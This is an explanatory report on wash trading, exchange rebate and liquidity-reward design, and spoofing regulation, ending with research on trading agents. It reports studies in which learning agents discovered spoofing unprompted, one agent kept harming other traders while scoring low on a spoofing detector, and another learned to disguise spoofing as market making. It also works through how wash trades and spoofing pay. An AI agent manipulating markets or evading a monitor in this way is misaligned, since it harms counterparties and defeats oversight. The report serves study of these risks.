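Suppose the two parts of the average have equal weight. Wash traders who all start at 0.9 and trade only with each other stay at 0.9. A market maker may also start at 0.9, but its customers mostly hold their positions and start at 0.1. If the customers trade only with such market makers, the market maker's score settles at about 0.63 and the customers' at about 0.37. A cutoff of 0.8 would then flag the wash traders but not the market maker.

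Many earlier methods look for closed circles, in which contracts return to the wallet that first sold them. A wash trader can evade these methods with irregular chains of wallets, and a stranger can accidentally break a circle by accepting one of the orders. The network method still works in these cases if the wallets trade mostly among themselves. When Sirolly and colleagues ran an earlier circle-based algorithm on the same data, it missed a large fraction of the suspicious volume that didn't form closed circles.

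Their method flagged nearly 25% of all volume in Polymarket's history and 14% of its 1.26 million wallets. The share varied widely over time. It began to climb in July 2024, peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back to about 20% in early October 2025. It also varied by type of market:

| Type of market | Share of all-time volume flagged |
|---|---|
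| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Politics | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency | 3% |

In single weeks, the share reached 95% in election markets and 90% in sports markets.

These are estimates, and nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to test them against. Sirolly and colleagues did find supporting evidence that their algorithm hadn't used. Many flagged wallets had sent money directly to each other or shared display names, and some of the resulting clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves. The largest clusters are therefore unlikely to have been ordinary customers. The evidence is less helpful for judging wallets near the cutoff, and moving the cutoff slightly could add or remove a lot of volume.

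Other estimates differ. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs classified about a third of trading in Polymarket's 2024 presidential election market as likely wash trading. Chaos Labs compared heavy traders' buying with their selling, and their holdings with their trading volume. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a much narrower test on 6.4 million trades in 600 markets. It flagged a trade only if one wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets swapped maker and taker roles in the same market within a few minutes. The median market's wash share was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%.

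The gap between 25% and 0.97% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The narrow test gives a lower bound because traders can evade it by spreading trades over a few extra wallets. A median also gives a tiny market the same weight as a huge one, so it would stay low if most wash trading occurred in a minority of markets. Still, the two results leave a wide range. The narrow test almost certainly misses a great deal, while the network method may flag some groups of active but independent traders.

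The motive is uncertain too. Polymarket's liquidity rewards pay for waiting orders, so they give little reason to wash trade. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that some traders may have hoped for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to past users based on their activity, but they don't claim to have established why anyone traded. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it planned an airdrop. During the period they studied, it charged no trading fees and didn't verify users' identities, so faking volume was cheap.

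The timing only partly supports the airdrop explanation. According to Fortune, news that Polymarket was considering a token came out in September 2024. The flagged share peaked three months later, but it had started rising in July. Traders could have guessed earlier that a token was coming, since airdrops are common among cryptocurrency businesses. Publicity is another possible motive, because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the previous day, and a burst of fake trades could move a market up the list. The clusters of wash traders typically lost money on their trades. Strangers occasionally accepted an order intended for a partner, usually at the wash trader's expense. The hope of a token would explain why wash traders might put up with such losses.

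Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". An outside trader who occasionally intercepts an order may get a good price, but everyone else sees only inflated volume. This matters more on a prediction market than on most exchanges because people often take high volume as a sign that the price reflects many people's views.

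### Who paid the fee, and who checked the other side?

Exchanges usually charge takers slightly more than they pay makers, so a trader who pays the fee and receives the rebate loses money by trading with himself. If Gu had used his rebate account for both sides, he would have received 43 cents and paid 50, losing 7 cents per contract. He made a profit because a wholesaler paid the fee. On PHLX, the fee was paid by the traders who were lured into trading. Polymarket charged no fee, and in the NFT calculation the tokens are worth more than the fee until enough wash traders have joined in. A fee larger than the reward therefore protects an exchange only if the same person pays the fee and receives the reward. The exchange Gu used lacked even this protection at its top tier, where a firm that traded directly and received the full 53 cents would have gained 3 cents on every contract it traded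 with itself.

The other safeguard is to check who is on each side of a trade. In Gu's case, each broker handled only one half of the trade. The brokers still became suspicious within two weeks and froze accounts, but Gu had access to others. Some exchanges may not want to check closely. According to Sirolly and colleagues, Cong and colleagues estimated that wash trades made up more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges, and suspected the exchanges of inflating the figures themselves to climb industry rankings.

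To expose the PHLX scheme, the exchange would have had to connect Kenny's visible one-contract order with his hidden orders on the opposite side. He placed the visible and hidden orders through different companies' accounts. Checking the two sides of each completed trade wouldn't have exposed the scheme, because the buyers were real and had no connection to him. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but a trader can get past that check by opening a second wallet.

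## How have exchanges changed what they pay for, and did it work?

Checking who is on each side of a trade doesn't discourage quotes that are genuine but useless, so exchanges have had to change which quotes count and what they pay or charge for them.

### Quotes at one cent and $100,000

Stock exchanges have long given some trading firms, called market makers, privileges in return for keeping both a bid and an offer on the book. Before December 2010, US exchanges set no firm limit on how far these quotes could be from the current price. A market maker that preferred not to trade could bid one cent for a $40 share and offer to sell it for $100,000. Such orders, known as stub quotes, met the requirement with almost no risk because nobody would normally accept them.

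In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered. Many traders withdrew their real quotes during the fall, so orders to sell at the best available price were filled at lower and lower prices until they reached stub quotes. Accenture's share price fell from about $40 to one cent. In a joint report, CFTC and SEC staff counted over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

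In November 2010, the SEC approved rules that banned stub quotes from the following month. For most of the day, market makers in large stocks had to quote within 8% of the best price on any exchange, so if the best bid was $40, they had to bid at least $36.80. Near the open and close, the limit was 20%. For most other listed stocks, it was 30%. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the maker had to replace it.

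The rule removed the most extreme quotes, but when the best bid is $40, a bid of $36.80 is still useful to a seller only after all the better bids have gone. The rule's effect in a crisis is also hard to isolate, because in 2013 US exchanges began to block trades outside moving price bands, which separately protects against one-cent trades.

### Charging for orders that rarely trade

Some exchanges have charged traders who send many orders but seldom trade. The usual measure is the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders, changes and cancellations a trader sends for each trade it makes. A high ratio can be a sign of spoofing, but honest market makers also have high ratios. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) reports that traders in US stock markets cancel 97% of orders before they are filled. It attributes the growth in these ratios to cheaper monitoring and to the spread of trading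 across many exchanges. For instance, a market maker with a buy and a sell order for one stock on each of ten exchanges has to change twenty orders whenever the price moves, even if nobody trades.

The Oslo Stock Exchange designed a charge to spare such makers. From September 2012, it charged 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message beyond 70 per trade, calculated monthly. A trader with 100 trades and 10,000 counted messages in a month would have been 3,000 over the limit and owed 150 kroner, or about $25. The exchange didn't count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved the price or quantity on offer. It also ignored completed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so a trader couldn't lower its ratio cheaply by making tiny trades.

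Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, tested the effect by comparing stocks whose market-wide ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day between January and April 2012 with stocks whose ratio had not. The charge was more likely to affect the first group. They measured how trading conditions changed in each group between May, when Oslo announced the charge, and September, when it took effect, and treated the difference between the two changes as the effect of the charge.

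The study found no statistically significant change in spreads or in the quantity on offer at the best prices, but the estimates are imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the spread in high-ratio stocks rose by 0.026 percentage points relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.116. The 95% confidence interval includes a rise of 0.25 points. The average spread that autumn was 2.8% of the share price, so the charge could have widened spreads by about 9%.

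Traders seem to have responded to the charge, but it is hard to tell how much. Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases in which an exchange member had a ratio above 50 in a particular stock in May. By September, these ratios had fallen by an average of 36%, while the lower ratios had risen by an average of 54%. Some of this may be chance, because an unusually high or low month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Members whose ratios were above 50 in the first half of September reduced them by only 3% on average in the second half.

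Similar charges had worse results elsewhere. The Italian exchange charged for order-to-trade ratios above 100, calculated daily, with no exemption for orders that lasted or improved the price. Jørgensen and colleagues report that Friederich and Payne (2014), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, found a 15% increase in spreads after this charge. In Canada, the regulator began to charge for messages as well as trades to fund its market surveillance, and spreads rose by 9% because fast market makers pulled back. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions, which is plausible because the exemptions protect orders that other traders can use. But the Canadian market makers were also uncertain how much they would owe, and three countries are too few to separate the effect of the exemptions from that of other differences.

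Oslo's exemptions also limit what the charge can prevent. The charge makes it more expensive to post orders and cancel them within a second, but a useless order far from the current price can stay on the book all day without adding to the count.

### Exchanges that quote but seldom trade

US stock exchanges also earn money for quotes. They sell a combined feed of their quotes and trades, which brought them more than $300 million in 2024, according to the investment newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Half of the income from each stock goes to exchanges in proportion to their share of trading, and half in proportion to their share of quoting, according to UTP Plan's *Summary of Market Data Revenue Allocation Formula*. An exchange earns quoting credit for every second its quote matches the best national price, and the credit grows with the quote's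 dollar value, so large, constant quotes in expensive shares earn the most.

Some exchanges now quote in ways that closely fit this formula. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the plan's members, who share the income, reported that some markets quoted almost continuously at the best national price, often in large quantities and in high-priced securities, with little increase in trading. They said this had caused "extreme distortions" in how quote revenue was divided. Quotes at the best available price are far more useful than stub quotes. The low volume suggests only that the formula may pay more for them than they are worth to traders.

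In June 2026, the members proposed to limit each exchange's revenue from quotes to five times its revenue from trades. An exchange that earned $1 million for its trades could receive at most $5 million for its quotes. The operating committee of the CT Plan, which governs the feed, calls this a narrow revision. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, has gone further and asked whether trades should carry more weight than quotes in the formula. The law firm Sidley warns in *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) that a cap could weaken the incentive to display orders and put more financial pressure on small exchanges. A cap would also leave an exchange at the limit with less to gain from useless quotes. It would have more to gain from inflated trading, however, because each extra dollar of trade revenue would allow it to keep up to five more dollars for quotes.

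### How Polymarket scores a quote

A liquidity reward can also take account of how useful a quote is likely to be. Polymarket scores each order by its size and by its distance from the midpoint, which is halfway between the best bid and the best ask. If v is the greatest distance that qualifies and s is the order's distance, then

score = ((v − s)/v)² × number of shares.

Polymarket can also multiply this score during a live game. The table shows the basic score for 500 shares when the limit is 3 cents.

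| Distance from midpoint | Weight per share | Score for 500 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 0.69 | 347 |
| 1 cent | 0.44 | 222 |
| 2 cents | 0.11 | 56 |
| 3 cents or more | 0 | 0 |

Stub quotes earn nothing under this formula. Because the weight is squared, moving from 2 cents to 1 cent quadruples the score. But a maker can make up for a worse price with a larger order. An order for 2,000 shares at 2 cents scores the same as one for 500 at 1 cent, even though a customer who wants 100 shares would prefer the smaller, closer order.

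Each market also has a minimum order size, so a maker can't collect rewards for offering a single share at a good price. Polymarket adjusts the midpoint for this cutoff, which makes it harder to shift with a tiny order like the one-contract bid Kenny used on PHLX. Gemini defines its midpoint as the average of the best bid and ask, so a one-contract order at a new best price could change every maker's measured distance from it.

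Polymarket's formula also favours makers who quote on both sides. It adds up the scores on each side of the market and normally uses the lower total. When the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, it uses a third of the higher total if that is more. Suppose a maker in this range quotes 500 shares on each side, 1 cent from the midpoint on one and 2 cents on the other. The sides score 222 and 56, so the maker gets a third of 222, which is 74. It would get the same without the weaker side, and gains from quoting there only if that side scores more than 74. Outside the range, a maker who quotes on only one side gets nothing.

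### What a lopsided or brief quote can earn

Under the rules that Gemini adopted on 10 November 2026, a maker must offer at least 100 contracts on each side, with no more than 10 cents between its own bid and ask. A one-sided quote scores zero. Once a maker passes this test, Gemini adds up all the maker's orders without checking whether the two sides are similar in size, so the rule is less strict compared with Polymarket's than it sounds.

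Polymarket uses a different method for its perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. It takes the harmonic mean of the bid score B and the ask score A, 2AB/(A + B), which is close to zero if either score is very small.

To compare the methods, suppose one maker puts 5,000 units on each side and another puts 100 on one side and 9,900 on the other, all at the same distance from the midpoint. A unit is a dollar for perpetual futures and a contract elsewhere.

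| Scoring method | Lopsided maker's score as a share of the balanced maker's |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% |
| Polymarket event contracts, midpoint from 10 to 90 cents | 66% |
| Polymarket event contracts, midpoint outside that range | 2% |
| Polymarket perpetual futures | 4% |

The timing of the measurements also matters. Polymarket checks its event markets at a random moment in each minute, whereas Gemini takes its snapshot at the same point every minute. A maker on Gemini could post its quotes a second before each snapshot and cancel them a second after, collecting the full reward while being exposed to trades for only 2 seconds in every 60. Polymarket's random checks would catch the same quotes only about 3% of the time. The advantage of Gemini's method is that the recorded order book and published rules determine the result, with no random draw. Gemini also forbids quoting without a genuine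 intent to trade, but to enforce this it has to notice the pattern and judge the maker's intent.

A related problem arises in markets that deliberately delay takers' orders, where a maker could earn rewards for an order that nobody has had time to fill. On sports markets, once the game has started, Polymarket counts an order toward rewards only after it has been on the book for as long as the delay.

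Makers divide a fixed pool according to their relative scores, so a high score doesn't always mean a high payment. Suppose a Polymarket event market has a pool of $100 a day, and its only maker quotes just long enough to appear in one sample. Under the published formula, that maker has 100% of the day's score and receives the whole $100. Gemini divides its pool equally among the day's snapshots and keeps the share of any snapshot with no qualifying maker. With 1,440 snapshots, the same maker would earn about 7 cents and receive nothing, because Gemini's minimum payout is $1.

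If a Gemini contract has a $500 pool and two makers score equally in every snapshot, each receives $250 even on a day with no trades. The payments may still be worthwhile, since anyone could have traded at those prices. But makers have a reason to place qualifying quotes where they are unlikely to trade, such as the back of a long queue on an exchange that fills orders at the same price in order of arrival. A quote behind 5,000 other contracts at the same price scores as much per contract as the one at the front, but it fills only after takers have used up the first 5,000.

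### Polymarket's newer rules for perpetual futures

The perpetual futures programme makes it harder to earn rewards without trading. Polymarket requires a maker to account for at least 1% of the volume that makers traded over the previous seven days. It doesn't count trades within one account or between accounts that it knows belong together. It then calculates

score = (maker score)^0.35 × (liquidity score)^0.65 × uptime.

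The maker score rises with the maker's share of trading until that share reaches 25%. The liquidity score measures how large and balanced the maker's quotes are, and how close they are to the midpoint. Orders within 0.05% of the midpoint get full weight, those up to 0.1% away get a quarter, and those up to 0.2% away get a tenth. Only the first $100,000 in each band counts on each side. Uptime is the share of snapshots in which the maker had qualifying quotes on both sides, and a maker with 50% uptime has its score halved.

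The caps stop one enormous order from taking most of the pool, and the trading requirement excludes makers who quote only where nobody trades. Above the 1% threshold, trading has a modest effect. Raising a maker's share from 1% to 25% multiplies its score by about 1.7, all else equal. The threshold matters much more, because a maker just below it gets nothing. Such a maker might find it worthwhile to make a few wash trades through an account that Polymarket can't link to it. The programmes' published terms give their formulas but no measured effect on spreads, so it remains unclear how much liquidity any of the rules has added.

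### Paying only for filled orders

In January 2026, Polymarket introduced maker rebates for its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets, where people bet on short-term price movements. It funded the rebates with a new fee on takers, returning 100% of the fees to makers from 9 to 11 January and 20% from 12 to 18 January.

The fee on 100 shares at 50 cents each was 78 cents. The next table shows what happens to a trader who takes both sides of such a trade. The last row covers a hypothetical programme in which the exchange adds its own money to attract makers.

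| Share of fees returned | Fee paid | Rebate received | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 cents | 15.6 cents | −62.4 cents |
| 100% | 78 cents | 78 cents | 0 |
| 120% | 78 cents | 93.6 cents | +15.6 cents |

When a rebate returns 20% of the trading fee, fake volume is expensive. At 100%, it is free, so any additional reward for trading, such as a hoped-for airdrop, makes it profitable. Above 100%, the rebate alone makes wash trading profitable, and a trader could make $1,560 by trading a million shares with itself. An exchange that runs several programmes at once has to compare the fee with the total a filled order can earn. Gemini, for example, lets the same order earn both a maker rebate and a liquidity reward.

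The table assumes that everyone trades at the same price. Relative to the value of the trade, Polymarket's fee was highest at 50 cents and close to zero for prices near zero or $1. It divided the rebates in each market according to makers' shares of "executed maker liquidity", so a wash trader's profit depends on how the exchange measures that liquidity. Suppose other people trade 10,000 shares at 50 cents and pay $78 in fees, of which makers get back 20%, or $15.60. Near the end of the 15 minutes, when the outcome is almost certain, a wash trader exchanges 10,000 shares with itself at 99 cents and pays less than 50 cents in fees. If the exchange counts every share equally, the wash trader has half the volume and receives about $7.80. If the exchange weights each trade by its fee, the wash trader receives almost nothing. Charging a fee larger than the rebate is therefore enough to make wash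 trading unprofitable only if the rebate for each trade depends on the fee for that trade.

### Do rebates and market-maker contracts make trading cheaper?

Rebates can make spreads look narrower without saving anyone money. Suppose competition leaves makers earning 2 cents per share on each side of the market. The exchange then pays them 0.3 cents per share and charges takers the same amount. Makers can offer prices that are 0.3 cents better and still earn 2 cents. The visible spread is then 0.6 cents narrower, but takers pay the same overall because the fee cancels out the better price.

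Malinova and Park found a similar result in *Subsidizing Liquidity* (2015), which examined the introduction of this kind of pricing on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Quoted spreads narrowed, but takers' costs didn't change once fees were included. Still, the narrower spreads led traders, particularly ordinary investors, to make more use of orders that trade immediately, and makers lost less to people with better information. So the rebates may have improved the market somewhat.

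Rebates can also harm customers whose brokers pursue them. In *Can Brokers Have It All?* (2016), Battalio, Corwin and Jennings found that limit orders tended to do worse on US exchanges with higher fees and rebates. A taker who can get the same price on several exchanges has reason to go first to the one with the lowest fee, so limit orders on high-fee exchanges wait longer. When they do fill, it is often because the price is about to move against them. If the broker keeps the rebate, the customer isn't compensated for these worse results.

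The argument that fees and rebates cancel out depends on makers being able to adjust their prices by small amounts. US exchanges quote most shares in whole cents, so a maker can't improve its price by 0.3 cents in response to a rebate. If a stock's spread is already one cent, the rebate may only attract a longer queue of orders at the same price, but where makers are undecided between two prices, it may lead some of them to choose the better one.

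The evidence for contracts that specify the service is more favourable. On some European exchanges, a company can pay a trading firm to keep the spread in its shares below an agreed maximum. *Paying for Market Quality* (Anand, Tanggaard and Weaver, 2009) studied 50 Swedish companies that did this and found that trading conditions improved. *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (Venkataraman and Waisburd, 2007) found that shares in Paris gained nearly 5% on average around the time such a firm began quoting prices for them. This gain is evidence of a net benefit because investors can take into account what the company pays for the service.

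However, these companies chose to hire a market maker, and they may have differed from others in ways that also affected their shares. Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, who also worked on the Oslo study, found separately that Norwegian companies were more likely to sign such contracts when they expected to raise money or buy back shares. Some of the improvement in other countries could therefore come from similar plans. The contracts are also most useful for small companies whose shares few people trade, so the results are weak evidence about paying for quotes in busy markets.

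The SEC's Transaction Fee Pilot, adopted in 2018, could have given clearer evidence of how rebates and fees affect trading in US stocks. It would have banned rebates in one group of 730 stocks, lowered the fee cap in another and left a third unchanged for comparison. Exchanges sued, and a federal appeals court struck the pilot down in 2020 before it began.

### US rules on fees and rebates

The SEC limits the fee a stock exchange can charge takers, which indirectly limits rebates because exchanges pay for them mostly out of fees. For shares priced at $1 or more, the current cap is 0.3 cents per share. The SEC voted in September 2024 to cut it to 0.1 cents. The exchange operator MEMX expects the cut to lower rebates (*Road to Implementation*, 2025). The SEC also decided to let stocks with narrow spreads trade in half-cent steps.

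A taker who buys a share and immediately sells it again currently pays a one-cent spread and two fees of 0.3 cents, or 1.6 cents in total. With a half-cent spread and two fees of 0.1 cents, the total would be 0.7 cents. Whether spreads would narrow that much depends on how makers respond to losing most of their rebates.

Neither change is in force yet. A federal appeals court upheld both in October 2025, as reported in Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds SEC Tick Size/Fee-Cap Rule, but Its Future Remains Uncertain* (2025). The SEC then postponed them until November 2026, and in June 2026 it postponed them again until November 2027. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) attributes the latest delay to the number of other system changes trading firms had to make in 2026. The SEC's chairman has told staff to review both changes by the end of 2026, so they may never take effect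 in their present form.

Another part of the 2024 package requires exchanges to make fees and rebates known at the time of each trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Regulation NMS Compliance Deadlines* gives the compliance date as the first business day of February 2026. Previously, an exchange could set a trader's rebate at the end of the month based on its trading volume that month, so a burst of trading in the last few days could raise the rebate on every earlier trade. Under the new rule, exchanges can still reward high volume, but they must base rebates on volume from a period that has already ended.

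The SEC also proposed in June 2026 to abolish its Order Protection Rule, a change that would make quotes themselves less valuable to exchanges. The rule generally stops a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. Brokers therefore have to monitor every exchange that might show the best price, including those with very little trading. Sidley notes that a new exchange can in effect make brokers connect to it simply by displaying such a quote. Without the rule, traders may be less willing to post good prices, because others could ignore them. Gayed quotes the SEC's trading director as saying in October that a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027, with recommendations on the fee cap at the same time.

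## Do trading agents learn to post orders they do not mean to fill?

Kenny used a misleading order on PHLX to collect rebates. Spoofing can also be profitable without a rebate, because a misleading order can get the spoofer a better price.

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares. The best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.01, with 500 shares on each side. The trader's 100 shares are last in the queue at $10.01. Selling at once would bring $10.00 a share, and waiting would bring a cent more if enough buyers arrive.

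| Step | Shares wanted at $10.00 | Shares offered at $10.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's offer is waiting | 500 | 500 |
| The trader adds a bid for 4,500 shares | 5,000 | 500 |
| Other traders buy everything on offer | 5,000 | 0 |
| The trader cancels the bid for 4,500 | 500 | 0 |

The large bid looks like strong demand. Other traders expect the price to rise, so some of them stop waiting and buy at $10.01. The spoofer sells its 100 shares, gains $1 compared with selling at once, and cancels the bid. It risks a large seller arriving before it cancels. Sellers have to fill the 500 shares ahead in the queue before they reach the spoofer's bid, but the spoofer could then end up with $45,000 worth of shares it didn't want.

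Traders respond to lopsided order books. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured this on Nasdaq in April 2023. A book counted as buy-heavy when the best bid was for more than twice as many shares as the best ask, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. In Apple shares, orders for immediate purchase arrived about nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one. A new sell order at the best ask had a 19.1% chance of filling within a second in a buy-heavy book, compared with 12.9% in a balanced book and 10.5% in a sell-heavy one.

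### What US law prohibits

The Commodity Exchange Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bans spoofing, which is placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it is filled. The definition depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, so an honest market maker may cancel nearly all its orders without breaking the rule. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading alone does not count as spoofing, which makes the rule hard to apply to a program that nobody told to spoof.

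García Arenas points out two gaps in the definition. It covers only commodities markets, including futures, so cases on stock exchanges rely on broader rules against manipulation. It also refers to cancelling, but a trader can get the same effect with an order set to expire a second later.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. The largest ended in a record $920 million settlement with JPMorgan Chase, whose traders had spoofed precious-metals and US Treasury futures.

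### From choosing manipulation to discovering it

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model of when a trader would choose to spoof. It represents a growing portfolio as a small grid, which the trader moves through by buying and selling two contracts, trying to reach a target square. One square is blocked, representing a contract that nobody is willing to trade. The trader can't get past the block with an honest order but can move it with a spoofing order.

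When honest and manipulative orders cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. From one square, spoofing reached the target in two moves, compared with four for honest trading. Raising the cost of each manipulative order from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading best in every square. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it remained among the best actions in some squares even when it moved the block only one time in ten.

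The model helps explain the incentive to manipulate the market, but its agent did not have to discover how. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues specified the manipulative actions and their effect on the market, then calculated the best strategy.

Byrd gave a trading agent only ordinary actions and placed it in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, 10 of whom tried to predict prices from the balance of orders in the book. The agent could buy at once, post bids slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel them, sell what it held, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation.

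Byrd also trained a separate program to recognise spoofing. He wrote a trader that spoofed on purpose, recorded its actions alongside those of honest traders, and trained a neural network to tell sequences of 20 actions apart. The network scores a sequence from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it closely resembles spoofing. He then used it in two ways while the agent was learning:

- One version reduced the reward for profitable trades. If a trade earned $100 and the detector's score was 0.9, the agent received a reward of only $10.
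- The other version scored each possible action before the agent took it, and made the agent less likely to choose those that would complete a suspicious sequence.

The table gives average results per simulated day. The last column is the average per trader who watched the order book, excluding the trader with the fastest connection to the exchange, whose results Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Agent's profit | Detector score | Book-watchers' result |
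|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy at once, sell or do nothing | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Could also post and cancel bids | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Same, with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Same, with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

With the full set of actions, the agent learned to spoof without being told to. It bought shares, posted bids it didn't need, waited for the traders who watch the order book to push up the price, and sold to them. Byrd presents the first agent as one that can't cancel orders, but that agent couldn't post waiting bids either, so we can't tell from the comparison whether removing cancellation alone would have prevented spoofing.

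The detector cut the spoofing score by at least 90% and left the agent about a third of its profit. It is less clear that the agent stopped misleading others, because the book-watchers still lost almost 50 times as much as they did when the agent couldn't post bids. Some of the agent's remaining profit may have come from patient buying at good prices, but losses this large suggest that its bids still influenced the book-watchers in ways the detector didn't flag. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation, in which a trading model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making.

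### Why a market maker's tolerance for inventory matters

A market maker's buy and sell orders rarely fill at the same time. A market maker that has bought more than it has sold holds inventory that loses value when the price falls. In García Arenas's model, this risk determines whether a profit-seeking algorithm will manipulate the order book.

In each period, the algorithm observes its inventory q and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or balanced. It can post a small or large order on either side, trade immediately or do nothing. A large order lasts for one period and usually tilts the book. The algorithm's reward is the change in its wealth minus αq², where α measures the market maker's aversion to holding inventory. García Arenas counts only a sequence of actions as manipulation, in which an algorithm that needs to sell posts a large buy order and then sells in the book it has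 tilted, or does the reverse when it needs to buy.

Suppose the maker holds two units of Apple stock and the book is sell-heavy. The Nasdaq estimates for a one-second period give it these choices:

| Order | Chance of filling in the first second | Expected inventory cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sell one unit | 10.5% | 3.7α |
| Buy one unit | 22.0% | 5.1α |

A filled order earns half the spread. The buy order earns more on average because it is more likely to fill, but it may leave the maker with three units. If α is less than about 8% of the half-spread, buying is better even ignoring the next second. A large buy order is better still. Its immediate payoff is the same as a small order's, because the model assumes that at most one unit fills, but it makes the book buy-heavy, which gives the maker's next sell order a 19.1% chance of filling.

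A maker with a very high α doesn't do this. It sells immediately and gives up half the spread, because the risk of acquiring a third unit is too great. García Arenas proved that above a certain α the algorithm never manipulates while it holds inventory. The same is true as the spread approaches zero, because waiting for a better price then gains it little.

Tolerance for inventory also affects whether the maker benefits when its large order fills. In simulations based on Amazon and Cisco shares, a very tolerant maker did better if the large buy order filled, because it could earn the spread again by selling the extra unit in a buy-heavy book. A somewhat less tolerant maker, with a higher α, still manipulated but did better if the order didn't fill. García Arenas calls only this second case spoofing. His definition is practical because, in a model like this, anyone can calculate which outcome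 the algorithm's reward favours.

He then tested whether real order books meet the conditions under which the best strategy includes manipulation. The main requirement is that sell orders fill more easily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less easily in a sell-heavy one. This held for all six Nasdaq stocks he examined, at decision intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. The large order also has to tilt the book often enough. For most of the stocks, 50% to 80% of the time was enough. Cisco and Intel required 80% to 96%, depending on the interval.

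García Arenas's conclusion that algorithms will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's order book is stronger than his evidence, since he tested the conditions on historical data and didn't run an algorithm on the exchange. His proof assumes that training finds the best possible strategy, which it may not. His estimates of how likely orders are to fill also come from order books that became lopsided for ordinary reasons. Some of those imbalances reflected real news about the company, and traders may respond less to an order with no news behind it.

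He also simulated two market makers that used learning algorithms. When they learned while trading, they began to coordinate, either by taking turns profiting from each other's large orders or by one following the other. A rival algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily make manipulation unprofitable.

### Can a learner find manipulation in noisy data?

A strategy can be profitable in theory but too hard for a learning agent to find. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026), using a different kind of manipulation. Their simulated market has no order book, so the agent can't post a misleading order. It can move the price only by buying and selling, and it has to finish its 21 trading steps with no shares.

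Manipulation is possible in the model because large trades move the price less per share than small ones do. A trade of v shares changes the price in proportion to v^0.1, so buying one share in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20 units, while selling all 20 at once lowers it by only about 1.35. An agent can profit by buying gradually and then selling everything in the last step, a pattern known as pump and dump.

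Trading costs make the opportunity small. With the paper's parameters, buying one share per step would lose about 0.105 on average, in the model's units of money, because the final sale would cost so much. Buying 0.07 shares per step would gain about 0.0005.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on 500 rounds of trading and compared it with a method that was given the correct formula for price changes but had to estimate the numbers in it from past orders. The table shows average profits over 1,000 test rounds. The formula method's profits are also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

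| Volatility | Learning agent | Formula, 500 past orders | Formula, 5,000 past orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| Medium (0.003) | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| Low (0.002) | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At medium and low volatility, the agent made a small but statistically reliable profit. The formula method did much worse with the same amount of data, because errors in its estimates led to costly trades. At the high volatility level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real price movements in Microsoft shares, the agent's profit was indistinguishable from zero. Even a trader who knew the exact formula and its parameters couldn't earn a reliable profit in the tests.

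The July study qualifies the earlier results because it suggests that limited experience may not be enough for an agent to find the best strategy when the gain is small compared with ordinary price movements. Byrd's agent had a very profitable strategy available and found it within ten simulated days, while García Arenas assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy however small the gain. But the July study tested pump and dump, and spoofing may be easier to learn because the spoofer sees within seconds whether its real order has filled.

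The reward is also a problem, because Tsaknaki and colleagues give the agent a positive reward for each purchase, in proportion to the price, although a purchase costs money. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and then the rules forced it to sell. When they reversed the sign of the reward, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Both patterns are profitable in this market, but the agent may have been following the immediate reward until the forced final trade, rather than discovering that its small trades moved the price.

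### What language models have done as traders

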